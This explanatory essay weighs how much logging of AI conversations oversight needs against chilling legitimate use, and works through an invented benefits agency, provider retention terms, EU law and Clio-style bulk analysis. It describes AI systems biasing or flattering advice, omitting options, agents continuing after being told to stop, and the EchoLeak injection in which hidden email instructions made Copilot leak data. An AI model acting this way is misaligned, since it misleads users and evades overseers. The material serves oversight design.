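# How much logging of AI interactions oversight needs without chilling legitimate use

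## What an AI interaction log contains and why keeping it is disputed

An AI interaction log is a record of an exchange between a person, or a program, and an AI system. The companies that run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude keep logs to show users their past chats, catch abuse and train new models. Employers keep them to audit work and investigate incidents. A log may be the only evidence of what a system advised before a decision went wrong. It also records a person's unfinished thoughts, often about things they would not put in an email. Anyone who sets a logging policy has to decide how much of that record oversight needs.

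The example agency is an invented public body whose 2,000 staff hold 100,000 conversations with AI systems each month. An official there is writing a memo on a backlog of benefit appeals. She pastes her draft into an AI system and asks it to compare hiring temporary caseworkers, settling small claims without a hearing, and waiting for next year's budget. She mentions that her director dislikes settling and that she suspects the cost figures for the caseworkers are wrong. The system searches the agency's document store, runs a short calculation and recommends settling.

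The least detailed layer of the log is metadata, which records facts about the exchange but not its words. In this case it would show the time (14:12 on a Tuesday), the official's account, the model version, the length of the input (900 words) and output (1,400 words), and the use of two tools. An auditor could establish from this that the official consulted the system before the memo went up, and which version she used, but not what advice she received. Metadata can still cause harm. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026), a comparison of five consumer chatbots, counts device identifiers, IP addresses and rough location as metadata.

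Content is the words and files in the interaction: her prompt, the draft memo, and the answer. It includes the recommendation to settle and the remark about the director.

Many current models also write a reasoning trace, the intermediate text that comes before an answer or an action. An overseer who wants to know why the answer favored settling would look there first, perhaps for a line that discounts the caseworkers because of the official's own doubts. The trace may not faithfully report what drove the answer, however. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* now lists "model thinking steps" among the data the company collects. The version in force in March 2026 did not list them.

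Tool calls are the actions a model takes through other software. In this exchange, the record of them contains the search terms, the documents the model opened and the code for the calculation. For a system that can send messages or change files, this record matters more than the conversation because it shows what the system did.

Finally, a log can contain records that software derives from the rest, such as a one-line summary of the chat, a stored "memory" that this user works on appeals, or a score from a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) estimating whether the exchange broke the rules. These records are small and people designing a log tend to forget them, but they can remain after everything else has been deleted.

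The layers matter because misaligned influence, which an overseer most wants to catch, may be invisible in most of them. Misaligned influence means an AI system steering what people believe or decide towards ends that they or their institution did not choose. Suppose the system favours settling whenever an official asks about an appeal, whatever the figures. Any one official's conversation would look like ordinary advice, and the metadata would not show the bias. Only someone who could compare the content of many such conversations would have much chance of noticing it.

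### Four decisions under one name

Logging involves at least four choices, though people argue about it as if it were one. Capture is what is recorded. Retention is how long the record is kept. Access is who inside the organisation may read it and for what purpose, including to train a model. Disclosure is who outside the organisation may obtain it, such as a court or a regulator.

An agency can set capture, retention and access separately. It could capture every layer, delete everything after a month, and require a written reason to open any conversation. It could also capture very little but let every line manager read it, which many staff would find worse. The retention limit determines how much captured material accumulates. At 100,000 conversations a month, the example agency would hold about 100,000 conversations at any time with a 30-day limit and 1.8 million with an 18-month limit.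 With no limit, the store would grow by 1.2 million a year.

Most disputes about logging concern only one of the four. Complaints that a company stores chats indefinitely are about retention, unease about strangers reading them is about access, and a lawyer's worry that a chat will be used as evidence is about disclosure.

The largest commercial dispute over AI logs in 2026 was mostly about access, though it looked like an argument over retention. In June Anthropic, the maker of Claude, made 30-day storage of prompts and outputs a condition of using its most capable models, including for customers who had previously used Claude with no storage. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks can be detected only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one gets through, and no single variation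 stands out. By default no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small set of approved reviewers may open them through a controlled path, for example when an automated system flags one, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do.

Customers objected to Anthropic's data retention requirement. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reported that Microsoft restricted its internal use of the models. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that the firms the company consulted generally accepted the value of a record but were concerned about who held and read it. A bank that lets an additional company hold its data has to tell its clients and amend its contracts, and rules on privileged legal material or drug-safety reports often require any human reviewer to be one of the firm's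 own people.

Anthropic responded with an arrangement that lets customers store the log in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of the log for signs of serious misuse and sends any flags to the customer's staff. Willing's headline overstates the change by describing the requirement as dropped. In November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still set a 30-day minimum retention period by default for Claude Fable 5.2, with a temporary exemption for eligible customers until the new storage is ready.

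### Who holds the record

The provider, the employer or the user's own device can hold the log, and the choice changes who has reason to worry. The settlement that pleased the banks would be less comforting to the official in the example agency, because it would move her words from a distant company's servers, where hardly anyone would ever read them, to storage that her own management controls. If she is careful because her director might read the remark she made about the director, customer-held logs give her more reason to be careful.

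Employers can already see more than staff may assume. ChatGPT's "temporary chats" stay out of the user's history, but OpenAI lets eligible business customers access them for 30 days through its Compliance API, a tool for retrieving workplace records, even if the workspace has set a different retention period.

Christakis notes that some technically skilled users now run open-weight models, which anyone can download, on their own machines. No company then stores, reviews or trains on their conversations. These models are usually smaller and weaker, often lack web access and other tools, and need hardware and skill that most people do not have. Unless the agency manages the machine, an overseer may have no record of the interactions.

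### What zero data retention leaves behind

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) defines zero data retention, a contractual setting, as keeping neither prompts nor responses once the company has processed a request. It applies to organisations that reach the models through an API, the interface by which other software calls a model, and OpenAI has to approve each customer. Without it, OpenAI by default keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs. Anthropic similarly deletes API data within 30 days ordinarily, with some exceptions, according to its *How long do you store my organization's data?*

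"Zero" refers only to the provider's copy of the content. OpenAI still collects account details and usage statistics. Some features, such as stored conversations and uploaded files, keep their data until the customer deletes it, whatever the setting. If the model calls an outside service, that service keeps what it receives on its own terms. If the official's system had queried a commercial database about caseworker salaries, for example, the database provider would hold the query. OpenAI also retains images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material, and it reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from a particular customer while it investigates severe risks. The agency can still record as much as it likes in its own log.

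The setting makes misuse harder to detect, since a provider that discards each exchange can judge only one exchange at a time. OpenAI acknowledges that this can miss behavior such as people probing safeguards repeatedly or coordinating across accounts, or an AI agent carrying on after its user has told it to stop. Its remedy, Private Safety Processing, resembles Anthropic's. Automated systems review related interactions together, in storage that the customer controls or that the customer's keys encrypt, and OpenAI learns only the category and severity of an alert. In both designs somebody still keeps the content, because finding patterns across conversations requires a record, though whoever sets the policy can choose who holds it.

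### What the consumer services keep

If the official pastes the same memo into a personal account on her phone, none of these business terms apply. The table lists the consumer terms from Google's notice, OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, as they stood between July and November 2026.

| Service | Ordinary chats | Temporary or incognito chats | Records that can last longer |
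|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | Chats already stripped of identity; anything OpenAI must keep for security or legal reasons |
| Gemini | 18 months by default; users can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit | 72 hours | Chats that human reviewers have read: up to 3 years, even if the user deletes the original |
| Claude | No fixed period; within 30 days once the user deletes them | No separate period given; not used for training | De-identified training data: up to 5 years. Flagged chats: 2 years. Their risk scores: 7 years. Feedback: 5 years |

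The last column deserves more attention than the headline periods. If Anthropic's systems flag a conversation in 2026, Anthropic may keep the text until 2028 and the score until 2033. Christakis points out that old scores can sensibly be used to check whether a classifier flags conversations more often than it used to. But for the last five years, the score could remain as a mark against the user when nobody has the text needed to check whether it was fair. An agency that keeps scores longer than content would create the same problem in its own log.

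AI companies normally train their models on users' chats. In 2025 King, Klyman and colleagues, in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, coded the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI against a scheme drawn mainly from California's privacy law. All six appeared to train on chats by default, and some kept chats indefinitely. The rules were hard to find, with OpenAI's spread over at least six documents. Christakis, who collected policies and screenshots in February 2026, found the same default at ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, while DeepSeek's policy permitted training without making the default clear. Users can usually opt out, but at OpenAI and at xAI, which makes Grok, clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button can still release the whole conversation for training. Both analyses rest on what companies publish, which is good evidence of what the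 companies permit themselves to do but weak evidence of what they do with the chats.

All five providers that Christakis studied also reserve the right to have people read chats. They rarely specify when a chat will be read, so users cannot tell whether theirs were. Google is the most candid, and asks users not to enter confidential information they would not want a reviewer to see. If users turn off the setting that saves their activity, Google's reviewers stop reading their chats to improve products but may still read them for safety. Christakis cites a British study in which 76% of chatbot users lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks.

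### The case for fuller logs and the case for thinner ones

Supporters of fuller logs argue that an agency can later delete what it stored but cannot recover what it never captured, and nobody knows in advance which conversation will matter. Misaligned influence is the hardest case, because each answer may be defensible alone and a bias may show only when someone compares hundreds of answers, along with the reasoning traces and the documents the system drew on. Similarly, an agent may take many small steps, each within its permissions, towards something no one authorised. A full record also protects staff. If the settlement scheme fails, the official can show what she asked, what the system told her and that she had doubted the figures. On this view, the privacy harm comes from people reading logs, and an organisation can prevent it without losing evidence by restricting access to the logs,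 having software review them first, and recording every time a person opens a file.

The argument for thinner logs starts from how much more a long conversation can reveal than a search query, including the fears, half-formed plans and opinions of colleagues behind a question. Institutions depend on people stating doubts, mistakes and unfinished thoughts plainly, and the official's agency should want her to voice her suspicion about the cost figures. If she expects others to read the conversation, she may leave the suspicion out. This is a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful, useful behaviour because they expect to be observed. She may instead take the question to her own phone, which is displacement, in which an activity moves to a channel that nobody logs for the agency. The agency then has no record, and a consumer chatbot company has the memo. Access rules do not fully solve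 this, because a new director can rewrite them and a judge can override them; a court once ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted. Christakis lists self-censorship among the harms of unclear confidentiality, though he asserts it more than he measures it. If the effect is large, it weakens the case for fuller logs even on oversight grounds, because the conversations most likely to go unrecorded are the sensitive ones in which an overseer would most want to look for misaligned influence.

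## Deciding what the record must be able to show

An agency can design a log by starting from the questions an overseer will ask and recording the fields needed to answer them. Most of those questions are versions of these four: what happened in this incident, who was responsible for this decision, whether people followed the rule, and whether the system is pushing many decisions in the same direction.

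Investigating one incident requires different records from finding a pattern across many. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), a survey of research gaps, separates causal analysis of a single incident from analysis across incidents, which looks for recurring contributors. An investigator of a single event needs nearly everything about it, while someone checking for bias in an AI's advice needs a few facts about each of thousands of interactions. The survey describes incident analysis in AI safety as nascent, so an agency has no settled list of fields to copy.

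A log is limited as evidence of responsibility because it shows whose account sent the prompt, but not who had the authority to accept the answer. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from an association of privacy professionals, warns that organisations often offer an organisation chart as evidence when they need to show a named reviewer, that person's decision authority and a route for escalating problems. The National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026), written for the audit committees of British public bodies, suggests asking whether accountability is clear even where the AI is part of a third party's product. The remedy is a sign-off in the case file that names the person who accepted or rejected the system's advice. This record is separate from the interaction log and doesn't reveal what anyone typed.

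Whether an overseer can check a rule depends a good deal on how the agency wrote it. To enforce "do not paste medical records into the system", someone has to read the prompts, or a filter has to check each one on entry and record whether it passed. To check "no letter leaves without a named reviewer", an overseer needs only the records of the letter going out and the sign-off.

To find out whether the system favours settling appeals, an analyst needs what officials asked, what the system recommended and which model version answered, but not the officials' names. Working out who was responsible for a decision depends on names and hardly at all on the wording of prompts. The agency can therefore store names separately from the text of the interactions, linked by a code that only a few people can match to a name. The analyst should still see the code, because forty identical recommendations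 are weaker evidence that the system favours settling if they all went to one official with a fixed idea than if they went to forty officials.

The table rates the layers of the log against the questions, along with the sign-off and the history of the system's settings. The ratings are judgements, and some would change with the system. For example, the row on tool calls does not apply to a chatbot without tools.

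| Record | What happened in this incident? | Who was responsible for this decision? | Was the rule followed? | Is the system pushing decisions one way? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Indispensable | Indispensable | Indispensable | Indispensable, but without names |
| Content | Indispensable | Useful | Useful | Indispensable |
| Reasoning trace | Useful | Unnecessary | Unnecessary | Useful |
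| Tool calls and what they returned | Indispensable | Useful | Indispensable | Useful |
| Derived records (summaries, scores) | Unnecessary | Unnecessary | Useful | Useful |
| System instructions, settings and their change history | Indispensable | Useful | Useful | Useful |
| Sign-off in the case file | Useful | Indispensable | Useful | Useful |

Logging the content of conversations is what most risks chilling legitimate use. Investigating an incident requires the full content of a few conversations, and nobody can identify those in advance. A sample may be enough to show a pattern, and the sample size needed can be calculated statistically.

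### What investigators of AI agents need

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) contains the most detailed proposal for such a record. It borrows from aviation and other fields that treat an accident as the end of a chain of causes, and sorts the causes of AI incidents into three groups. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training, its standing instructions and its "scaffolding", the code that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors come from the particular job, such as a vague request, a broken tool or a web page with hostile instructions hidden in it. Cognitive errors occur when the agent overlooks or misreads its inputs, chooses badly or carries out a sound plan wrongly. The paper uses this term to describe behaviour, without assuming that the agent thinks as a person does.

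They then match each kind of information to the causes it can reveal. User prompts and outside material, such as web pages, can reveal only contextual factors. Reasoning traces, the agent's responses and actions, and metadata can reveal all three groups of causes. Investigators also need documentation of the system, a log of changes to it, and details of each tool. To run an incident again, they need the model version, system instructions, settings, prompt and retrieved documents, which can be called the replay fields.

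Two episodes they cite show why the change history belongs in the record. In May 2025 somebody altered the standing instructions of xAI's chatbot Grok to make it give a set response on a political topic, and Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. A month earlier, an OpenAI update had made GPT-4o markedly sycophantic, and the company could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately, might have caused the problem in combination. The conversations could show that each system was biased across many chats at once, but finding the cause required knowing what the company had changed.

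EchoLeak, the main case Ezell and colleagues work through, shows how far an inquiry can get without logs. It was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that Microsoft fixed after outside researchers reported it. An attacker could send an email containing hidden instructions that made Copilot disclose confidential data without any action by the user. From the public record, Ezell and colleagues could establish that the filters had missed both the malicious email and the outgoing data. They could not establish whether the model had misclassified the hidden text as a user's request or had classified it as hostile and followed it anyway. Those faults need different fixes, and investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts and the reasoning trace to tell them apart.

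Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers store complete inputs and outputs by default, for both the model and the software around it, with timestamps and anonymised user identifiers. Incident reports would include only redacted extracts, the exact version and a description of the tools, but investigators could ask for the rest. Whoever holds the complete logs would keep them for a default initial period, and could extend it for an investigation or for riskier uses, such as agents that can spend a user's money.

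The paper argues for capturing a lot by reasoning from examples. It does not measure how often investigations fail because a particular layer is missing. It lists privacy among the constraints but does not estimate how full capture affects the people recorded.

### One incident with layers missing

Suppose the example agency lets an AI agent sort incoming appeals, and an administrator changes its settings so that it can send letters without waiting for approval. A week later, in March, a caseworker gives the agent 60 appeals and types "clear out the late ones". The agent searches the document store and opens two notes on deadlines. The current note allows 60 days to appeal, but an older one that nobody remembered to remove allows 30. The agent applies the older note and sends rejection letters to 12 people who had appealed in time. In May one of them complains.

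Without metadata, the agency cannot connect the letter to a session, an account or a model version. It also cannot find the other batches the agent handled between the settings change and the complaint, so it may never learn about the other 11 people.

Without the prompt, nobody can tell whether the caseworker ordered rejections or asked for a sorted list. The prompt's wording is part of the cause, because "clear out" could mean either, and it matters a great deal to her if the agency may discipline her.

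The investigation would most likely go wrong if the record left out the tool calls. The 30-day limit would then have no visible source, and the obvious guess would be that the model made it up. The agency would warn staff about invented facts, or change models, and leave the old note in the store, where it could cause the same error again. A file name alone may not help, since someone could change or delete the file in April. The record needs a copy of what the agent read, or a reference to an archived version.

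Losing the reasoning trace matters less. Investigators would still know that the agent opened both notes, though not why it preferred the older one, and the trace might not have given the true reason, as Ezell and colleagues acknowledge. With the replay fields, investigators can run the request fifty times with the old note in the store and fifty times without. If the wrong rejections stop when the note is gone, they know what to fix. This works only while the vendor still offers the same model version. If the vendor has withdrawn it by May, the trace becomes the best evidence left about the agent's choice, which is a reason to rate it useful rather than unnecessary.

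If the agency kept no history of its settings, it could explain why the letters were wrong but not why they went out unread. The caseworker would probably take the blame for skipping a check that the administrator had switched off. The inquiry would not need a one-line summary of the session.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's logging duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These are AI systems in products that safety law already regulates, such as medical devices (the Act's Annex I), and stand-alone systems for sensitive purposes such as hiring or assessing who qualifies for public benefits (Annex III). If the example agency were in the EU, the duties would arguably cover the agent that rejected 12 appeals, but probably not the chatbot an official used to draft a memo on the appeals backlog.

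Under the EU AI Act's record-keeping rule, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). The events must be relevant to one of three purposes: identifying when the system may present a risk or has been substantially modified, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the deployer monitor it in use. A provider is the organisation that develops the system or sells it under its own name, and a deployer is the organisation that uses it. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* points out that the Act does not specify which data to record.

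Remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist, is the exception. For these systems the law lists minimum fields: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. This is a fairly thin record, with metadata, a human sign-off, and content only where the system found a match. Operators need not keep the faces that matched nobody, so an auditor with only the minimum record could not study the matches the system missed.

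*Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's guide, requires providers to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives deployers the same duty. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control, so an agency whose vendor holds the logs depends on the vendor to keep them and should agree in the contract how it will get access to them. Article 26 also requires employers to tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

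None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Systems already in use by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. The amendments did not change the logging rules in Articles 12, 19 and 26.

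### How data protection law limits the same log

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any log that contains personal data, and officials' prompts nearly always contain some. Its data minimisation principle allows an organisation to collect only the personal data it needs for its purpose. Its storage limitation principle requires the organisation to delete or anonymise that data once it is no longer needed for that purpose.

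The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, adopted its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) for public consultation. To minimise data, the guidelines recommend that companies gathering training data define precise criteria before collection, filter out categories of data that the purpose does not need, and anonymise or pseudonymise what remains where feasible. These steps can also be applied to logs. The example agency could mask claimants' identity numbers before storage and replace staff names with codes.

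The AI Act sets a six-month minimum for keeping logs but lets the log's purposes determine what it contains. This avoids a general conflict with the GDPR, under which each item must serve the purpose and may be kept only until that purpose ends. Where the two still conflict, Articles 19 and 26 of the Act both allow data protection law to override the six-month minimum. *AI logging under the EU AI Act*, a post on the data protection blog datenschutz notizen, calls the six months a "legal baseline" for retention schedules. After six months, the agency needs its own reason to keep the log.

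Free text is harder to limit, because no ordinary filter will recognise which remarks are surplus. An official might mention in a prompt that her director dislikes settling, which serves none of the three purposes in Article 12. The agency can argue that investigators need whole prompts, as the appeals incident suggests, and protect the remark by restricting who may open the log. That seems defensible, but regulators have not yet decided the question. Fazlioglu (2026), in *EU AI Act*, finds tension and even inconsistency between the Act and the GDPR, and attributes it to the Act being product safety law while the GDPR protects a fundamental right. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* (2026) reported in June that the Commission and the EDPB were preparing joint guidelines, with a final version possible by the end of the year.

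The July amendments made one kind of pattern analysis easier. To test whether a system treats ethnic groups differently, an analyst may need to know people's ethnicity, which the GDPR protects especially strictly. The European Union already let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias, and the amendments extended that permission to deployers and to other AI systems. An organisation may use the sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic data, would be inadequate. It must document who opens the data, keep it from others, and delete it once the bias is corrected. The permission covers biases likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause unlawful discrimination, so it would not clearly cover a system that nudged officials towards settling.

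### Standards for audit logs

Australia's government standard places more emphasis on recording the system than the conversation. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 4* requires agencies to make their AI systems auditable from end to end. It suggests that audit logs include the system version and any change to how the system operates, along with who made the change, why and under what authority. Such a log would have revealed the administrator's change in the appeals incident. The suggested settings also include capturing inputs and outputs, but each agency can decide whether to enable this, which is the most contested choice.

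The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, will be more specific. It covers event logging in AI systems, with common capabilities, requirements and an information model, and is meant for use alongside a risk management system. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that it had reached the final draft stage and that a European companion, prEN 18229-1, had gone out for comment. The companion is meant to connect the technical work to the AI Act, so that organisations that follow it can presume they comply with the law. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gives 14 June 2027 as the publication date for the European version of the logging standard, which would be less than six months before the first duties begin. An agency buying a system now should probably write its own list of fields into the contract and leave room to revise it.

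### Keeping everything in case it matters

Supporters of fuller logs would object that an agency that keeps only the fields it expects to need will be missing the one it ends up needing. Nobody designing a log for the appeals agent would have thought to include a forgotten note about deadlines.

The agency only had to foresee that somebody would one day ask where a figure in a letter came from, though, not the note itself. With a record of retrieved documents, it could answer that question for any figure. Aviation investigators work in a similar way. The classification system that Ezell and colleagues take as a model sorts the causes of accidents into four levels, from the unsafe act up to the organisation's practices, without anyone having to predict the next crash.

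Keeping everything is not really possible. A conversation log may not record the state of the tools an agent uses, such as the contents of a shopping basket before and after. The National Audit Office observes that office software now runs AI features in the background, sometimes without the user noticing. Somebody always chooses what to capture, and an agency that says it keeps everything has usually accepted the vendor's defaults. In Europe, it would also struggle to defend "it might be useful one day" as a purpose under the GDPR.

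The objection is much stronger when applied to the first few weeks, before anyone has reported a problem. There is a good case for capturing content broadly, keeping it briefly and stopping deletion when a complaint or an alert arrives. European lawmakers chose something similar for the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces parts of the Act. The Office can order the operator of a system it supervises to retain whatever data the Office considers necessary for checking compliance. The length of the initial retention period still matters, because an order cannot recover data the operator has already deleted, and the appeals complaint arrived two months after the letters.

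This arrangement is worst at catching a gradual bias in the system's advice. No single conversation prompts a complaint that would stop its deletion, so the early ones are gone by the time someone suspects a pattern. The agency could keep a random sample of conversations for longer, with the names removed. It could also put a fixed set of test questions to each new model version and store the answers, which would contain nobody's private thoughts. The agency would still need the sample to catch any bias that appears only when officials ask questions in their own words.

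## Working out how much record is needed to detect misaligned influence

The number of conversations an agency must keep depends on the form the influence takes. Some influence is visible in a single conversation. If an official asks about the appeals backlog and the system invents a court ruling that obliges the agency to settle, a reader with that conversation and access to the case law can find that the ruling doesn't exist.

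A slight bias shows up only across many conversations. For example, the system might recommend settling 55% of the time when an unbiased adviser would recommend it half the time.

An AI system can influence a decision by leaving out an option, and no passage in its answer will show this. For example, an official might ask how to shorten the backlog, listing no options, and get an accurate answer that never mentions temporary caseworkers. A reader would notice the omission only if they already knew what a full answer should contain. The record of tool calls sometimes helps, because it can show that the system opened a note on caseworker costs and then left it out of the answer. If the system never searched for the note, the log will contain no trace of it.

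### How Clio reads conversations in bulk

Staff at the example agency could not read 100,000 conversations a month, and their colleagues would object if they tried. AI companies have had the same problem on a larger scale. One answer is to let software read everything and show people only descriptions of large groups of conversations. The best-documented system of this kind is Anthropic's Clio, which the company renamed Anthropic Insights in August 2026. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works.

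A run begins with a sample of conversations in a restricted environment. A language model answers a set of questions about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done. Software converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and a standard algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into groups. A model reads some of the answers in each group and writes a title and description. Because a large run can produce thousands of groups, the model also sorts them under broader headings. An analyst then browses the result as a map or a tree.

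Clio protects privacy at four points in this process. The model that summarises conversations has instructions to leave out private details. Software discards any group with too few conversations or separate accounts. The model that describes the groups has the same instructions as the first, and another model deletes any description that still contains private details. Tamkin and colleagues count a detail as private if it could identify an individual, a 15-person business or a village of 100 people. They rely on measured error rates and offer no mathematical guarantee of anonymity, which is difficult to give for free text.

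In an accuracy test, Clio sorted 19,476 artificial conversations, in 15 languages, whose topics were already known. It put 94% of them in the right one of 20 categories, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second artificial set, about harmful topics such as making illegal drugs, its accuracy was 84%. Reviewers also compared 200 real conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The errors were usually in summaries of long conversations, which left out some of the subjects discussed.

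Sorting conversations by topic is easier than judging which option a piece of advice favors, so these figures are weak evidence of how well such a system would detect biased advice. The method can still be used to look for bias, because analysts choose the questions. The agency could ask which option the answer recommended in each conversation about appeals, and software would count the replies. The computing cost would be small. Tamkin and colleagues estimated $48.81 at 2024 prices to process 100,000 conversations, the number the agency handles each month.

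Getting the question right is harder. In a trial that Anthropic (2026) ran with research groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each group used software to answer its own questions about roughly 250,000 conversations. Poorly worded questions could sort conversations into misleading categories, and the errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. The groups practiced on WildChat, a public collection of chats, where they could compare the software's answers with the text. WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked on it failed on Claude's conversations.

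Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that when a question requires an answer for every conversation, the model supplies one even if the conversation gives it no basis for one. An analyst who asked "What did this answer leave out?" would therefore get an omission for each of the 100,000 conversations. Anthropic recommends offering a "nothing notable" option. It might be even better for the agency to list the known ways of reducing a backlog and ask which of them the answer mentioned.

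Clio reduces how many people read conversations but not how much the organisation must capture, and Anthropic leaves customers with zero-retention agreements out of the analysis. After the analysis, the agency could delete the text and keep the counts, but it could then never analyse the old conversations to answer a new question. Tamkin and colleagues also caution that Clio cannot prove a pattern is absent and is no use for finding a single extreme case.

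### How well grouping protects people

Tamkin and colleagues measured privacy with an automated auditor, a model that rated text from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody). In a run on 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the raw texts scored 1 or 2, compared with about 1.5% of the summaries. No group description scored below 4. The auditor was right on 98% of 1,237 test examples.

To test the system in 2026, Anthropic gave a privacy laboratory at Imperial College London the group descriptions from the three outside studies, $1,000 of computing credit and two weeks to identify a user. The laboratory identified nobody, but it linked one group to a popular open-source software project because the description repeated phrases peculiar to that project. Anthropic did not regard this as a privacy breach, since thousands of unrelated people might use the same tool, but it plans to raise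 the minimum group sizes substantially.

The result is encouraging, though two weeks is short and Anthropic wrote the definition of a breach. Its staff had also checked every description by hand before release, so an agency that ran similar software without that check could not assume the same protection.

Publishing the conversations themselves is much riskier, even without names. Li (2026) used language models to re-identify scientists from published transcripts of interviews about AI at work. The interview script for another part of the same collection included an assurance that nothing participants said would be personally attributed to them. An agency releasing logs to outside researchers should therefore treat transcripts without names as personal data, and prefer to release counts.

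### What 1.5 million conversations showed

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of how AI conversations might distort people's judgement, used Clio to analyse 1,499,397 consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It defines people as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not true to their own values, or their actions go against those values.

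A transcript rarely shows what someone values or what they did next, so the study mostly measures the potential for distortion. Reality distortion potential means the conversation could leave the user with false beliefs. Value judgement distortion potential means the user hands moral judgements to the AI, for example by asking whether they are a good person. Action distortion potential means the user hands the AI decisions that depend on personal values, such as what to write to an estranged partner.

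A small model first screened out irrelevant conversations, leaving 110,233. A stronger model then rated these as none, mild, moderate or severe on each measure. Severe ratings were most common for reality distortion potential, at 0.076% of all conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. An example would be an AI telling a user they are right about a government plot. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe rating on at least one of the three measures, compared with under 1% in software development.

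To validate the ratings, a person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales. The stronger model matched the person's rating 74% of the time and came within one level of it 96% of the time. In a separate test, the screening model discarded about 12% of the conversations that the stronger model would have rated moderate or severe.

Neither test measures how often the stronger model rates an ordinary conversation as severe, which is the error rate that matters most for something this rare. The model rated about 1,140 conversations as severe reality distortion. If it wrongly gave that rating to 1% of the 110,233 conversations it read, those errors alone would produce about 1,100 such ratings. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as high-precision estimates. One in 1,300 is a reasonable number to plan with, but the true rate could be several times lower.

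The study also rates risk to the user regardless of the model's aims, if it has any, which is different from measuring misaligned influence. Reality distortion potential usually came from flattery, where users looked for confirmation of what they already believed and the AI gave it, and rarely from outright invention. Flattery pushes people in different directions depending on what they believe, whereas a system that favours settling pushes them all towards settling. The rating rules for reality distortion also exclude wrong calculations and bad advice on subjective matters, so a system that regularly overstated the cost of temporary caseworkers could score "none" every time. Omissions would often escape a severe rating too, because the rules generally treat failing to correct a false belief as less serious than confirming one.

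In the study, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential, even when they appeared to have adopted false beliefs because of the AI. An agency that keeps only the conversations that users complain about will therefore miss people who are content with bad advice.

Retention limits also weakened the study's evidence on change over time. Anthropic does not keep ordinary conversations long enough to compare one year with the next. It keeps conversations longer when users have clicked a feedback button on them, so Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 of those. Moderate and severe ratings became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the kind of person who clicks the button may also have changed, and the researchers could not tell whether that explained the increase. A small random sample from each month, kept for a year, would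 have made the comparison much easier to interpret. The researchers also examined each conversation alone, so they could not detect influence that builds up on one user over several weeks.

### How many conversations it takes to find a rare case

Suppose that 1 in 1,300 of the agency's conversations contains a serious fault that a careful reader could recognise, and that the agency picks conversations at random for someone to read. The chance that a sample of *n* conversations contains no case is (1 − 1/1,300)ⁿ, so a sample of about 3,900 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. If the reader recognises only 90% of the cases, the sample has to grow to about 4,330 for the same chance of finding one.

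This is just over 4% of a month's conversations. Reading them at five minutes each would take about 360 hours, and there is a fair chance that it would turn up only a handful of cases. If the reader found none, the agency could be reasonably confident that the rate was below 1 in 1,300, but not that the fault was absent. Detecting a fault one-tenth as common would require ten times the sample. The agency's true rate may well be that low, because officials mostly ask about work and the consumer study found its highest rates in personal matters.

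Software can scan all 100,000 conversations, but it produces false alarms. At a rate of 1 in 1,300, about 77 conversations would be real cases, and software that caught 90% of them would flag 69. If it also wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, it would add about 1,000 false flags, so only about one flag in 15 would be real.

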